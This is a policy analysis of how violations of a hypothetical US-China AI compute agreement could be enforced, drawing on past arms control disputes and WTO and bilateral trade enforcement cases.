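To stop the current run, sanctions would have to coerce the violator into switching off a cluster it could keep running. If they cost a $20 trillion economy 3.3% of its annual output, the average in past successes, the violator would lose about $360 billion by the end of the run. A government that expected a decisive lead in AI might accept that loss, especially if it thought the sanctions would end soon after the run did. It would be more likely to stop if the sanctions were certain to continue until it gave up the model.

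## What happened after arms control violations were found?

Governments rarely respond to violations with sanctions alone. In the best-known arms control disputes of the past 40 years, they also used negotiation, offers of aid, threats to leave a treaty and sometimes bombing. For five of these disputes, this section describes when other states detected the violation and when they declared it, how they responded, whether the violation stopped, and what the violator kept.

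### The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited US and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. Large radars take years to build, so a state planning a forbidden nationwide defence would have to start with them. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward, where they would be little use for guiding interceptors over the interior. In mid-1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty permitted.

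President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later he removed the qualification "almost". Some in Washington doubted that any response would follow. In October 1983, Reagan's national security adviser had sent him an article by Senator Malcolm Wallop, which is preserved in the White House's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Wallop argued that politicians in a democracy hesitate to declare a violation because they must then propose a new policy to make up for it. He also thought that legal disputes over Soviet compliance distracted Americans from the military balance. In this case the legal point proved useful, because the radar was too big to hide and its location was hard to explain away.

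The United States stayed in the treaty and put pressure on the Soviet Union mainly by withholding the next one. In 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop building the radar if the United States gave up modernising its own radars in Greenland and Britain, but the United States refused. In September 1987 Soviet officials let members of Congress walk through the unfinished building, and a month later they halted work on it. In 1988 the United States said it would conclude no new treaty on strategic arms until the Soviet Union had dealt with the radar. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it without conditions. The next month the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet legislature that the radar had violated the treaty.

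The violation stopped, and the Soviet Union kept nothing useful from it. But the Soviet Union lost little by giving up the radar, which had never operated. Soviet planners had apparently chosen the site to save money, since building on the permafrost farther north-east would have cost much more. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power almost two years after the discovery, cared far more about arms agreements and better relations with the West than about the radar. Nobody knows whether the same pressure would have persuaded his predecessors to give it up.

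### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. According to American officials, Russia got around the ban by splitting its tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729. They said Russia fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over short distances from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

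Russia began testing the missile in 2008, and by late 2011 American officials suspected a violation. The Obama administration raised it with Moscow in 2013 and publicly declared a breach in July 2014. It did not name the missile, partly to protect its sources, and Russian officials said they had no idea which missile the Americans meant. They did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States published its designation in late 2017, and then they said its range was less than 500 km. They also accused the United States of a breach, saying that its missile defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

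The American response built up slowly. The two sides discussed the missile in the treaty's joint commission. In December 2017 the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies involved and began research on a comparable missile, which the treaty allowed. By then Russia had deployed the 9M729. NATO as a whole endorsed the accusation only in December 2018, more than four years after Washington first made it. The same day, the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. It suspended its own obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty that August.

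Russia kept the missile, and Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russian forces had been firing it at Ukraine. The United States became free to build missiles of the same class. This is very close to the "tails we're even" outcome that Iklé feared. Russian leaders had complained since the mid-2000s that the INF Treaty barred them from building missiles that neighbours such as China were free to build, so the threat to end it is unlikely to have worried them. American commanders also wanted missiles of this range in Asia, which made it easier for the United States to leave the treaty.

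### North Korea's nuclear weapons

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons, but it did not let inspectors in until 1992. It told them that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990. IAEA chemists tested samples from the site and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it had declared. When the agency demanded to see two suspected waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board declared the country in non-compliance on 1 April.

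North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994 it escalated the dispute by unloading about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor. The rods contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The Clinton administration sought UN sanctions and studied plans to bomb the reactor complex. A visit by former president Jimmy Carter reopened talks, and in October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze the reactor and the plant that extracted plutonium, and inspectors monitored the freeze. In return it received fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors less suited to making weapons.

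Roberts notes that Robert Gallucci, the US negotiator, thought sanctions had done much to persuade North Korea to agree. The Security Council had not yet imposed any, so it was mainly the threat of sanctions that had this effect. The oil and reactors promised to North Korea clearly mattered too.

The freeze held for eight years, which was an achievement. But the fuel rods and any plutonium separated earlier stayed in North Korea, and the government secretly began work on enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. After American officials confronted it about this in October 2002, the United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the NPT in January 2003 and extracted the plutonium from the stored rods. It tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

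The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 within five days of the test. The resolution ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and banned sales to it of heavy arms, luxury goods and anything useful for its nuclear and missile programmes. But by then more than 13 years had passed since the IAEA declared the original violation, and North Korea had a weapon to protect. Talks led to another shutdown of the reactor in 2007, but North Korea carried out its second nuclear test in 2009 and its sixth in 2017.

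The UN imposed much tougher sanctions on North Korea in 2016 and 2017, but enforcing them depended heavily on China, which handled most of North Korea's trade and did not want a neighbouring government to collapse. Russia had less and less reason to help after it invaded Ukraine. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions, ending 14 years of UN expert monitoring, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Outside estimates in 2025 put North Korea's arsenal at about 50 warheads.

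### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it was a party to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. The United States blamed the Syrian government within days and prepared to bomb Syria. The threat looked less credible after the British parliament voted against taking part and President Obama asked Congress for approval, which it might well have refused.

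Russia, Syria's main protector, then proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons. The United States and Russia agreed on terms on 14 September, 24 days after the attack, and the Security Council endorsed them unanimously. By the end of October, inspectors had confirmed that Syria had wrecked the production equipment it had declared. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014.

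Air strikes could not have removed so much of Syria's chemical arsenal, and hitting the storage sites might have spread the poison. The threat of strikes worked because American bombing could have turned the civil war against President Bashar al-Assad, and because Russia wanted to prevent the bombing. Assad's government could also keep fighting without sarin, so giving it up did not threaten the government's survival.

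Syria did not give up all its chemical weapons. By the spring of 2014, Syrian forces were dropping chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, on rebel areas. In April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed about 90 people. The UN Security Council had promised in 2013 to impose measures if Syria cheated, but this required another vote. Russia and China had vetoed a sanctions resolution five weeks before the Khan Shaykhun attack. The United States instead fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase. In April 2018, after an attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck three more sites.

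Investigators have confirmed fewer chemical attacks after 2018. The strikes may have helped, but by then Assad's government was winning the war and had less need for chemical weapons. Syria began cooperating fully with inspectors only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. This fits the pattern Roberts found in 2001, in which compliance followed a change of regime.

### The Iran deal comes apart

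In the Iranian case, both sides have accused each other of violations. In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, and the others lifted many of their sanctions. The American ambassador told the Security Council that Iran would give up two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and 98% of its enriched uranium. The limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to get from an open or discovered violation to what the agreement forbids. US officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

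In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. The US government regarded the deal as a political commitment that it could leave, while Iran regarded the exit as a breach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), Iran complained that the remaining parties had failed to preserve its economic benefits, exceeded one limit after another from July 2019, and in February 2021 ended the extra monitoring that the deal required.

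Iran responded to the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal with reciprocal suspension, meaning that it stopped meeting its own commitments in answer to the other side's violation. It could cite a paragraph of the deal that allowed this. But the United States did not return to the deal, and Iran's growing uranium stockpile gave its opponents a stronger case against it. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which by the IAEA's measure would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Britain, France and Germany filed a formal complaint in January 2020 but waited more than five years to restore UN sanctions.

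### How snapback works

The deal's negotiators knew that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. They therefore included a snapback, a clause that restores suspended sanctions unless a vote is taken to stop it. The Security Council put the clause into Resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The procedure runs as follows:

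1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be a significant failure to keep the commitments. It does not have to prove the charge.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. Any permanent member can veto that resolution, including the state that made the accusation.
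4. If the Council does not adopt it, six earlier resolutions on Iran, with their sanctions, apply again at midnight after the thirtieth day.

The accuser can stop the process during the 30 days by telling the Council that the two sides have resolved the problem. The returning sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts that companies signed lawfully while sanctions relief was in force. This rule made firms more willing to do business with Iran.

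Snapback reversed the usual effect of the veto, so an accuser with a veto could ensure that sanctions returned. The threat was weakened because an accuser could carry it out only once, and because Iran had said in advance that it would then stop keeping its side of the deal. The clause was also due to expire on 18 October 2025.

The Trump administration tried to use snapback in August 2020. The other parties to the Iran nuclear deal replied that the United States had given up that right by leaving the deal, and the Security Council's president agreed. The UN secretary-general declined to act while the question was in dispute, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021. Snapback removed the need to prove a violation, but states could still argue about who was entitled to start it.

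On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany, which had remained in the nuclear deal with Iran, triggered the process for restoring sanctions. They offered a delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that on 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed with the same four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

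### How Russia and China treated the restored sanctions

Russia's ambassador told the Security Council on the eve of the sanctions' return that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). In October 2025, Russia, China and Iran argued in a joint letter that the three European governments had stopped keeping their own commitments and had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure, and that Resolution 2231 had expired. The UN Secretariat disagrees and treats the sanctions as in force.

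Russia and China have also blocked oversight of the sanctions. A committee of Council members is supposed to oversee them with help from a panel of experts, but as of September 2026 the committee could do no work because Council members could not agree on a chair. The National reports that Russia and China rejected all eight candidates for the panel. On 17 September they vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that France said it would study how to enforce the sanctions, and that one option is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one several governments set up for North Korea.

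According to VOA (2026), an American ambassador told the Council that Russia had breached the restored resolutions by buying ballistic missiles from Iran and, in January 2026, supplying it with attack helicopters. The resolutions never banned Iran's oil exports, most of which went to China before the 2026 war.

Snapback removed the veto from a single decision, as its drafters intended. But enforcing sanctions takes many later decisions, from choosing a committee chair to inspecting cargo, and states that reject the first decision can obstruct the later ones. The drafters of an AI agreement could make more of these steps automatic, for example by naming the experts in advance, but they could not make a large trading partner stop trading with the sanctioned state.

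### Strikes and the loss of inspection

Iran faced military force before the UN sanctions returned. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the inspection agreement that the NPT requires, because Iran had not explained traces of nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, in an operation it had prepared long before, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff by the end of the month, according to an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). In September Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for the inspectors' return, but it declared that agreement over in November, after the snapback of UN sanctions and a further resolution by the Board.

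The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Their targets included its nuclear programme, missile forces, security services and leadership. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Fighting resumed about two weeks later, and the 60-day period for negotiating a full agreement ran out on 17 August. In early December Iran's foreign minister still described the memorandum as a basis for talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). At that time, however, the Strait of Hormuz remained closed to most shipping and the US navy was blockading Iran.

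The strikes damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but nobody outside Iran can say how far they set the programme back. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or of about 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels. It could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted some of this material. This finding reflects a lack of information and does not show that Iran is building a bomb. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the first strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). They have since returned to the Bushehr power plant, but not to the bombed sites.

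Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while it is under threat of attack. The IAEA rejects this, and Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's argument is self-serving, but a government that expects inspectors' reports to be used for choosing targets has a strong reason to keep inspectors out, and bombing followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. In September 2026 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, but the Council's members could not agree on whether the subject was still on their agenda.

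### What separated the partial successes from the failures

| Case | Detected | Declared | Main responses | Did it stop? | What the violator kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Mid-1983 | 1984–85 | US refusal to conclude a new arms treaty (1988) | Yes. Work halted in 1987, and Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar in 1989 | Nothing useful |
| 9M729 missile | By late 2011 | July 2014 | Talks, export restrictions (2017), US withdrawal (2019) | No | The missile |
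| North Korea | 1992 | April 1993 | Threats and an aid deal (1994), UN sanctions (from 2006) | Plutonium production paused from 1994 to 2002, then resumed | Nuclear weapons |
| Syria | August 2013 | August 2013 | Threat of force and supervised removal (2013–14), air strikes (2017, 2018) | Partly. Chemical attacks resumed by spring 2014 | Undeclared chemicals and expertise |
| Iran | July 2019 | January 2020 | Strikes (2025, 2026), snapback (2025) | Unknown | Possibly 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium |

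Five cases are too few to establish a success rate. These are well known largely because they went badly or dragged on, and a list of famous disputes leaves out both small violations that officials settled quietly and mistaken accusations, such as the one against Iraq in 2003. The possible causes of each outcome are also hard to separate. The Soviet Union, for example, gave up its radar under a new leader, as relations with the West improved and after years of American pressure. Nobody can observe what North Korea would have done in the 1990s without the Agreed Framework.

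The five cases provide the least evidence about force between equals. Governments threatened or used force against Syria, North Korea and Iran, all far weaker than the United States. Against Moscow, which could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, Washington relied on talks, modest economic measures and the threat of having no treaty, an approach that worked once and failed once. The cases therefore cannot show whether the United States or China could coerce the other by force.

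These cases do suggest that what the violator wants from the other side matters a great deal. Gorbachev wanted a new arms treaty, Assad wanted to avoid being bombed, and North Korea in 1994 wanted fuel and reactors. In each case the other side could provide or withhold what the violator wanted, and the violator gave something up. Russia wanted little from the INF Treaty by 2014. Iran did want sanctions relief, but after 2018 it had good reason to doubt that it would last. In late 2026 its foreign minister asked what the point of an agreement was if it might be broken two months later, according to *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile* in the Hindustan Times. Any violator asked to delete a trained AI model in exchange for a promise would have the same doubt.

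Compliance also required some states to give up more than others. The Soviet Union gave up an unfinished building, and Syria gave up weapons it could fight without. North Korea's leaders came to see nuclear weapons as the guarantee of their survival, and no sanction or offer since 2006 has mattered as much to them.

Unity among the enforcers helped but was not enough. Russia's cooperation made the removal of Syria's declared weapons possible in 2013, and its vetoes later shielded Syria from sanctions. Yet the Security Council was unanimous against North Korea in 2006 and still failed, because it acted after the test. In the Krasnoyarsk case, the United States needed no coalition because it was withholding its own signature. A US-China agreement would have the same advantage if each side could withhold, on its own, something the other wanted.

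An AI violation would differ from these cases most in how little time it left for a response. Four years of argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar did no harm because American satellites had found it before it was finished, and an unfinished radar can't detect anything. The hidden cluster would complete its training run in less time than American officials took to go from suspecting the 9M729 missile to declaring a breach. Even the fastest of these responses would only just be quick enough. If the two governments agreed on terms 24 days after discovery, as quickly as Washington and Moscow did over Syria, and the violator switched off the cluster that same day, the run would stop on day 114 with about 3.9×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP completed. Removing Syria's declared chemicals took 306 days from the attack, and a response that slow would end more than three months after the training run had finished.

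## How are trade agreements enforced, and how well does it work?

Trade law has the most developed system for enforcing promises between states. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members include the United States and China, rules on complaints and can authorise an injured state to retaliate. Its founders tried to remove an obstacle present in the arms control disputes, where a permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself or an ally.

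### From complaint to retaliation

A government that thinks another WTO member has broken the rules must first ask it for talks. If the talks don't settle the dispute within 60 days, the government can request a panel, usually of three trade experts. The accused state can block the first request, as the United States did on 24 November 2026 when Brazil challenged new American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If the complainant asks again, the panel goes ahead unless every member, including the complainant, agrees to stop it. The same rule applies to adopting a ruling and authorising retaliation.

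A panel that finds a violation tells the losing side to comply with the rules within a "reasonable period". If the two sides later disagree about whether it has complied, a second panel decides. If the losing side has not complied, the two sides have 20 days to agree on compensation, after which the complainant can ask for permission to retaliate. An arbitrator settles any dispute over the amount of retaliation, and should do so within 60 days of the compliance deadline, according to the economist Anderson.

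| Step | Time the rules allow |
|---|---|
| Talks | 60 days |
| Panel and appeal | About 12 months |
| Compliance period | Usually up to 15 months |
| Setting the amount of retaliation | 60 days |
| Total | About 31 months |

Hard cases take much longer. The United States complained about European subsidies to the aircraft maker Airbus in 2004 and won the right to retaliate in 2019. Even on the official timetable, a complaint filed on day 90 about the hidden cluster would lead to retaliation around day 1,030, two years after the training run finished.

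Retaliation at the WTO is a countermeasure that would otherwise break the rules, usually a tariff on the violator's goods. *World Trade Organization Remedies and the Assessment of Proportionality* (2007) notes that domestic courts, by contrast, rarely let the victim of a violation break the law in return.

The remedy is mild because retaliation must be equivalent to the harm the violation causes, and it covers only harm after the compliance deadline. The loser owes nothing for earlier harm. For example, the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in March 2002. The WTO ruled against them, and the European Union prepared to tax $2.2 billion of American exports in return. The United States dropped the tariffs in December 2003 and paid no compensation for the roughly 20 months of protection its steelmakers had received.

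Suppose an unlawful subsidy brings the violator $100 million a year, costs its trading partner the same amount, and lasts for the five years that a dispute takes. The violator keeps the $500 million it gained in that time, whether or not it then stops. If it carries on, retaliation cancels only its future gains. The violator therefore does better than in Iklé's "tails we're even" outcome, where it only breaks even.

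This restraint follows from the purpose of trade remedies. Vidigal (2022) argues in *Remedies and Compliance* that they exist mainly to stop disputes from growing into uncontrolled rounds of retaliation, and that complainants want the other side to change its conduct, not to pay damages. This approach works tolerably well for trade because exporters mostly want future sales, which can resume once a foreign tariff is gone.

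### How often losers comply

By the end of 2019, members had filed 535 complaints and panels had issued 205 original reports, but only 14 disputes had reached arbitration over retaliation. Vidigal infers that more than 90% of cases ended in compliance or a settlement that satisfied the complainant. The true figure is probably lower, because a complainant that expects little from retaliation may give up, but most losing governments evidently did comply or reach an acceptable settlement.

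Vidigal also lists the 16 disputes in which members had won the right to retaliate by June 2022. They used it in six, and in another three the threat alone produced a change that the complainant accepted. One of these three concerned American rules that made shops label meat with its country of origin. In December 2015 Canada and Mexico won the right to retaliate by about $1 billion a year, and Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork within two weeks. But Canada and Mexico had begun the case seven years earlier.

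Governments that retaliate tend to put very high tariffs on a few products whose makers have political influence, rather than small tariffs on many products, because the retaliating country's own consumers and factories pay the tariffs.

### Cotton and online gambling

In 2002 Brazil complained that American subsidies encouraged farmers to grow too much cotton, which pushed down the world price. A panel agreed in 2004, and in 2007 a second panel found that the changes the United States had made were inadequate. Brazil asked to impose $3 billion in retaliation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The WTO Brazil-U.S. Cotton Case*, the arbitrators allowed $147.3 million a year for one group of subsidies, plus an amount that varied with American spending on export credit guarantees, which insure loans to foreign buyers. On this basis, Brazil announced retaliation of up to $829.3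 million for the year beginning in April 2010.

Brazil did not want to retaliate only through tariffs, because its manufacturers relied on American parts and materials. It asked for cross-retaliation, which means suspending obligations in a different area from the violation. The arbitrators allowed this for any amount above a yearly threshold. Brazil could therefore direct $268.3 million of its retaliation at targets such as American patents and copyrights, whose owners had influence in Washington despite having no stake in cotton.

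In an interim deal that April, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and Brazil held off retaliating. By the time the United States stopped in October 2013, it had paid nearly $496 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. A new farm law in 2014 took cotton out of the main price and income supports, and the United States made a final payment of $300 million. In return, Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and promised not to challenge the new cotton programme while the law remained in force.

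This was a success for Brazil, but it took 12 years, and for more than three of them the United States paid Brazil to tolerate continuing subsidies. Cotton growers in four poor African countries were also hurt by the subsidies, but their governments never brought a case. The deal let Brazil spend some of the money on cotton projects in Africa, but this fell well short of giving those growers their own compensation (Carnegie Endowment, 2010).

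The United States also reduced the penalty without cutting back the programme. The arbitrators' formula gave extra weight to guaranteed loans that went through Brazilian banks. In 2010 American officials barred those banks from the guarantees and removed Brazil as an eligible destination for the exports. The amount of retaliation Brazil was allowed fell, although total use of the guarantees had risen since 2008. A violator of an AI agreement could similarly adjust its conduct to lower a penalty set by a formula.

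Brazil also tried to recover some of what the United States had gained by complying late. The United States had ended one subsidy about a year after the deadline. According to Grossman and Sykes, Brazil requested a one-time $350 million to cover the subsidy payments made after the deadline. The arbitrators refused because the subsidy no longer existed.

The gambling case began in 2003, when Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, complained that American laws kept its online casinos from serving American customers. The WTO ruled in 2005 that the United States had not shown that it applied its ban equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. A second panel found in 2007 that nothing had changed. Antigua put its losses at $3.44 billion a year, but the arbitrators allowed only $21 million, an amount the American economy produced in less than a minute.

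Like Brazil, Antigua won the right to suspend American copyrights and patents. It talked of selling American films and music without paying their owners but never did, and the United States kept its restrictions. ECDPM's *WTO Retaliation Rights for Developing Countries* attributes the failure to the rule that ties retaliation to the trade lost. A small country loses little trade in absolute terms, even when the loss is ruinous for it, so its permitted retaliation is also small. Brazil could threaten retaliation about 40 times as large. The United States and China are both large enough to hurt each other, so a weakness like Antigua's would matter mainly if other countries joined an AI agreement and one of the two broke its promises to them.

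### The court without judges

A WTO ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case. WTO governments appoint those members by consensus. The United States argued that the body had invented obligations nobody had agreed to, and it blocked new appointments until only one member remained in December 2019. Since then, a government that loses a case has been able to "appeal into the void", which keeps the ruling from taking effect because the body cannot hear the appeal.

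By September 2026, governments had appealed rulings to the WTO's non-functional Appellate Body 25 times, including four times in the past year, according to the WTO official quoted in Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States did so in February 2026 after losing a case that China had brought over clean-energy tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. On 24 November, 132 members proposed filling the Appellate Body's vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States again refused.

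The WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system has stopped working, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Many disputes still end in settlements, and a ruling can still take effect if the loser doesn't appeal. The EU recently won the right to retaliate against the United States over duties on olives, according to SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. China, the EU, Brazil and others have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators, but the United States has not joined them. Members brought 55 cases between the breakdown and October 2026, about eight a year, down from more than 20 a year before. Trade conflict has hardly declined, so governments are probably pursuing more of their disputes outside the WTO.

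The WTO's founders ended the accused state's veto over rulings but let any member veto the appointment of judges. A powerful state could therefore stop the system from working without blocking any particular decision, as with the committee that was supposed to oversee the restored sanctions on Iran. Neither the United States nor China can now count on a binding WTO ruling against the other.

### The Phase One agreement

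The Phase One agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 2020, did not use judges to settle disputes. It paused a trade war in which the United States had put tariffs on about $370 billion of Chinese imports. China promised to better protect foreign companies' intellectual property, to stop pressing them to hand over technology, and to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels.

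Under the dispute chapter of the 2020 US-China Phase One trade agreement, a side with a complaint takes it to the other side's officials, then to more senior ones. The two sides have 90 days to resolve it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2025). After that, the complaining side may take proportionate action, such as suspending one of its obligations or imposing a tariff, and it decides for itself what is proportionate. The accused side may not retaliate if it thinks the action was taken in good faith. If it thinks the action was taken in bad faith, its remedy is to withdraw from the agreement.

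No third party can delay this process, and neither side can veto it. In the hidden-cluster case, an injured state that complained on day 90 could act on day 180. That is still late, but it is more than two years earlier than under the WTO's timetable. The weakness is that the accused state can only accept a penalty or end the whole agreement, so it could end the agreement over even a modest penalty that it considered unfair.

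Nobody found out whether the procedure would work on a large violation. The economist Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted Chinese purchases of $288.8 billion against a commitment of $502.4 billion, as The Jakarta Post (2022) reported. China had met 57% of its commitment and bought none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic disrupted trade in both years, and Bown told Semafor in 2026 that the targets had been "completely unrealistic". If so, the shortfall is weak evidence about whether China keeps commitments that it is able to meet.

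The United States imposed no penalty for the shortfall when the two years ended. It kept most of its earlier tariffs, but these were a weak response because China already faced them. In October 2025, almost four years later, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it respond to violations of trade agreements with tariffs and other restrictions. In its *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), USTR puts the shortfall at more than $217 billion and also alleges failures on intellectual property, technology transfer, agriculture and financial services. The law firm Baker Botts (2025) was surprised that the notice did not mention the agreement's own dispute chapter.

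### The Geneva truce

The two countries had an even looser arrangement in 2025. In talks in Geneva that May, the United States agreed to cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30% for 90 days, and China agreed to cut its own from 125% to 10%. China also promised to suspend or remove other measures it had taken against the United States since early April, including controls on rare-earth exports.

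Less than three weeks later, President Trump declared that China had "totally violated" the deal. American officials complained that China was slow to release critical minerals. China replied that the United States had broken the deal by issuing export guidelines on AI chips, stopping sales of chip design software and planning to revoke Chinese students' visas, as Bodeen (2025) reports in *China says U.S. violating tariffs truce with moves on AI chips*. The joint statement from Geneva had not mentioned any of these American measures, so China's complaint rested on what it thought the truce implied.

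The American complaint was also uncertain, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the delay might be "a glitch in the Chinese system" or intentional, according to Axios' *China accuses U.S. of violating trade truce, vows "forceful measures"*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States was meanwhile taking certain actions to show China how it felt to be on the other side. Each government was withholding something the other wanted, without any finding that a violation had occurred.

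It worked reasonably well. The two presidents spoke on 5 June, negotiators meeting in London agreed within days on how to carry out the truce, and the United States lifted its restrictions on chip design software in early July. Both sides could reverse their measures by issuing licences. But the dispute did not settle what the truce required, and in November 2026 American officials were warning of possible Chinese failures to comply with the later truce of autumn 2025, according to Moroses (2026).

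Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China's trade record is a reason not to sign any AI agreement with it. They say China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to escape the obligations, while the rule of law holds the United States to its own. Phase One gives this some support. But the United States was the violator in 11 of the 16 disputes on Vidigal's list, and China in none, so American courts and agencies have not kept the United States from defying trade rulings for years. China's absence from the list doesn't show that it complies better, since some experts think its industrial policies are too broad for the WTO to handle case by case.

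### What an AI agreement could borrow

Negotiators could agree in advance on a graded list of responses. Submitting a chip register late might lead to extra inspections, an undeclared cluster might allow the other side to suspend particular trade concessions, and a training run above the cap might allow it to suspend many more. A government tempted to cheat would then know roughly what response to expect for each violation. The injured state would also have less need to argue that its response was proportionate under general international law, because the agreement itself would permit that response.

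The United States already uses graded threats in its trade policy, though it sets them alone. In November 2026 USTR proposed tariffs of up to 15% on European goods, with a reserve rate of 20% if it judges that the EU has not kept its commitments, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). For China the reserve rate would be up to 40%. The United States has also suspended port fees on Chinese ships instead of abolishing them. The fees return automatically unless the United States renews the suspension, according to The Legal 500's *USTR Proposes 2-Month Extension Of Suspension Of Section 301 Maritime Actions* (2026). Officials can apply a measure they have already drafted much faster than a new one.

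It is also useful to let the injured state act first and have its action reviewed later. Under many regional trade agreements, according to Vidigal, a complainant can retaliate as soon as the compliance period ends, and the other side must then show that the retaliation is excessive. In one such case, Uruguay retaliated against Argentina in a dispute over used tyres, and a regional court reviewed the amount afterwards. An AI agreement could go further and drop the compliance period for serious violations. That would make wrongful retaliation more likely, so the early measures should be ones that the injured state can reverse and compensate for if it turns out to be wrong.

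The WTO's method for setting the amount of retaliation would be much harder to apply to an AI agreement. Arbitrators can estimate how far a subsidy lowered the price of cotton, but a rival's unlawful AI model has no market price. Computing time is the easiest thing to measure. By day 90, the hidden cluster has run above the cap for 61 days, or about 146 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is worth about $290 million, roughly a third of the retaliation Brazil threatened over cotton. That is probably too little to deter anyone, so negotiators would have to set the penalty well above the measurable harm.

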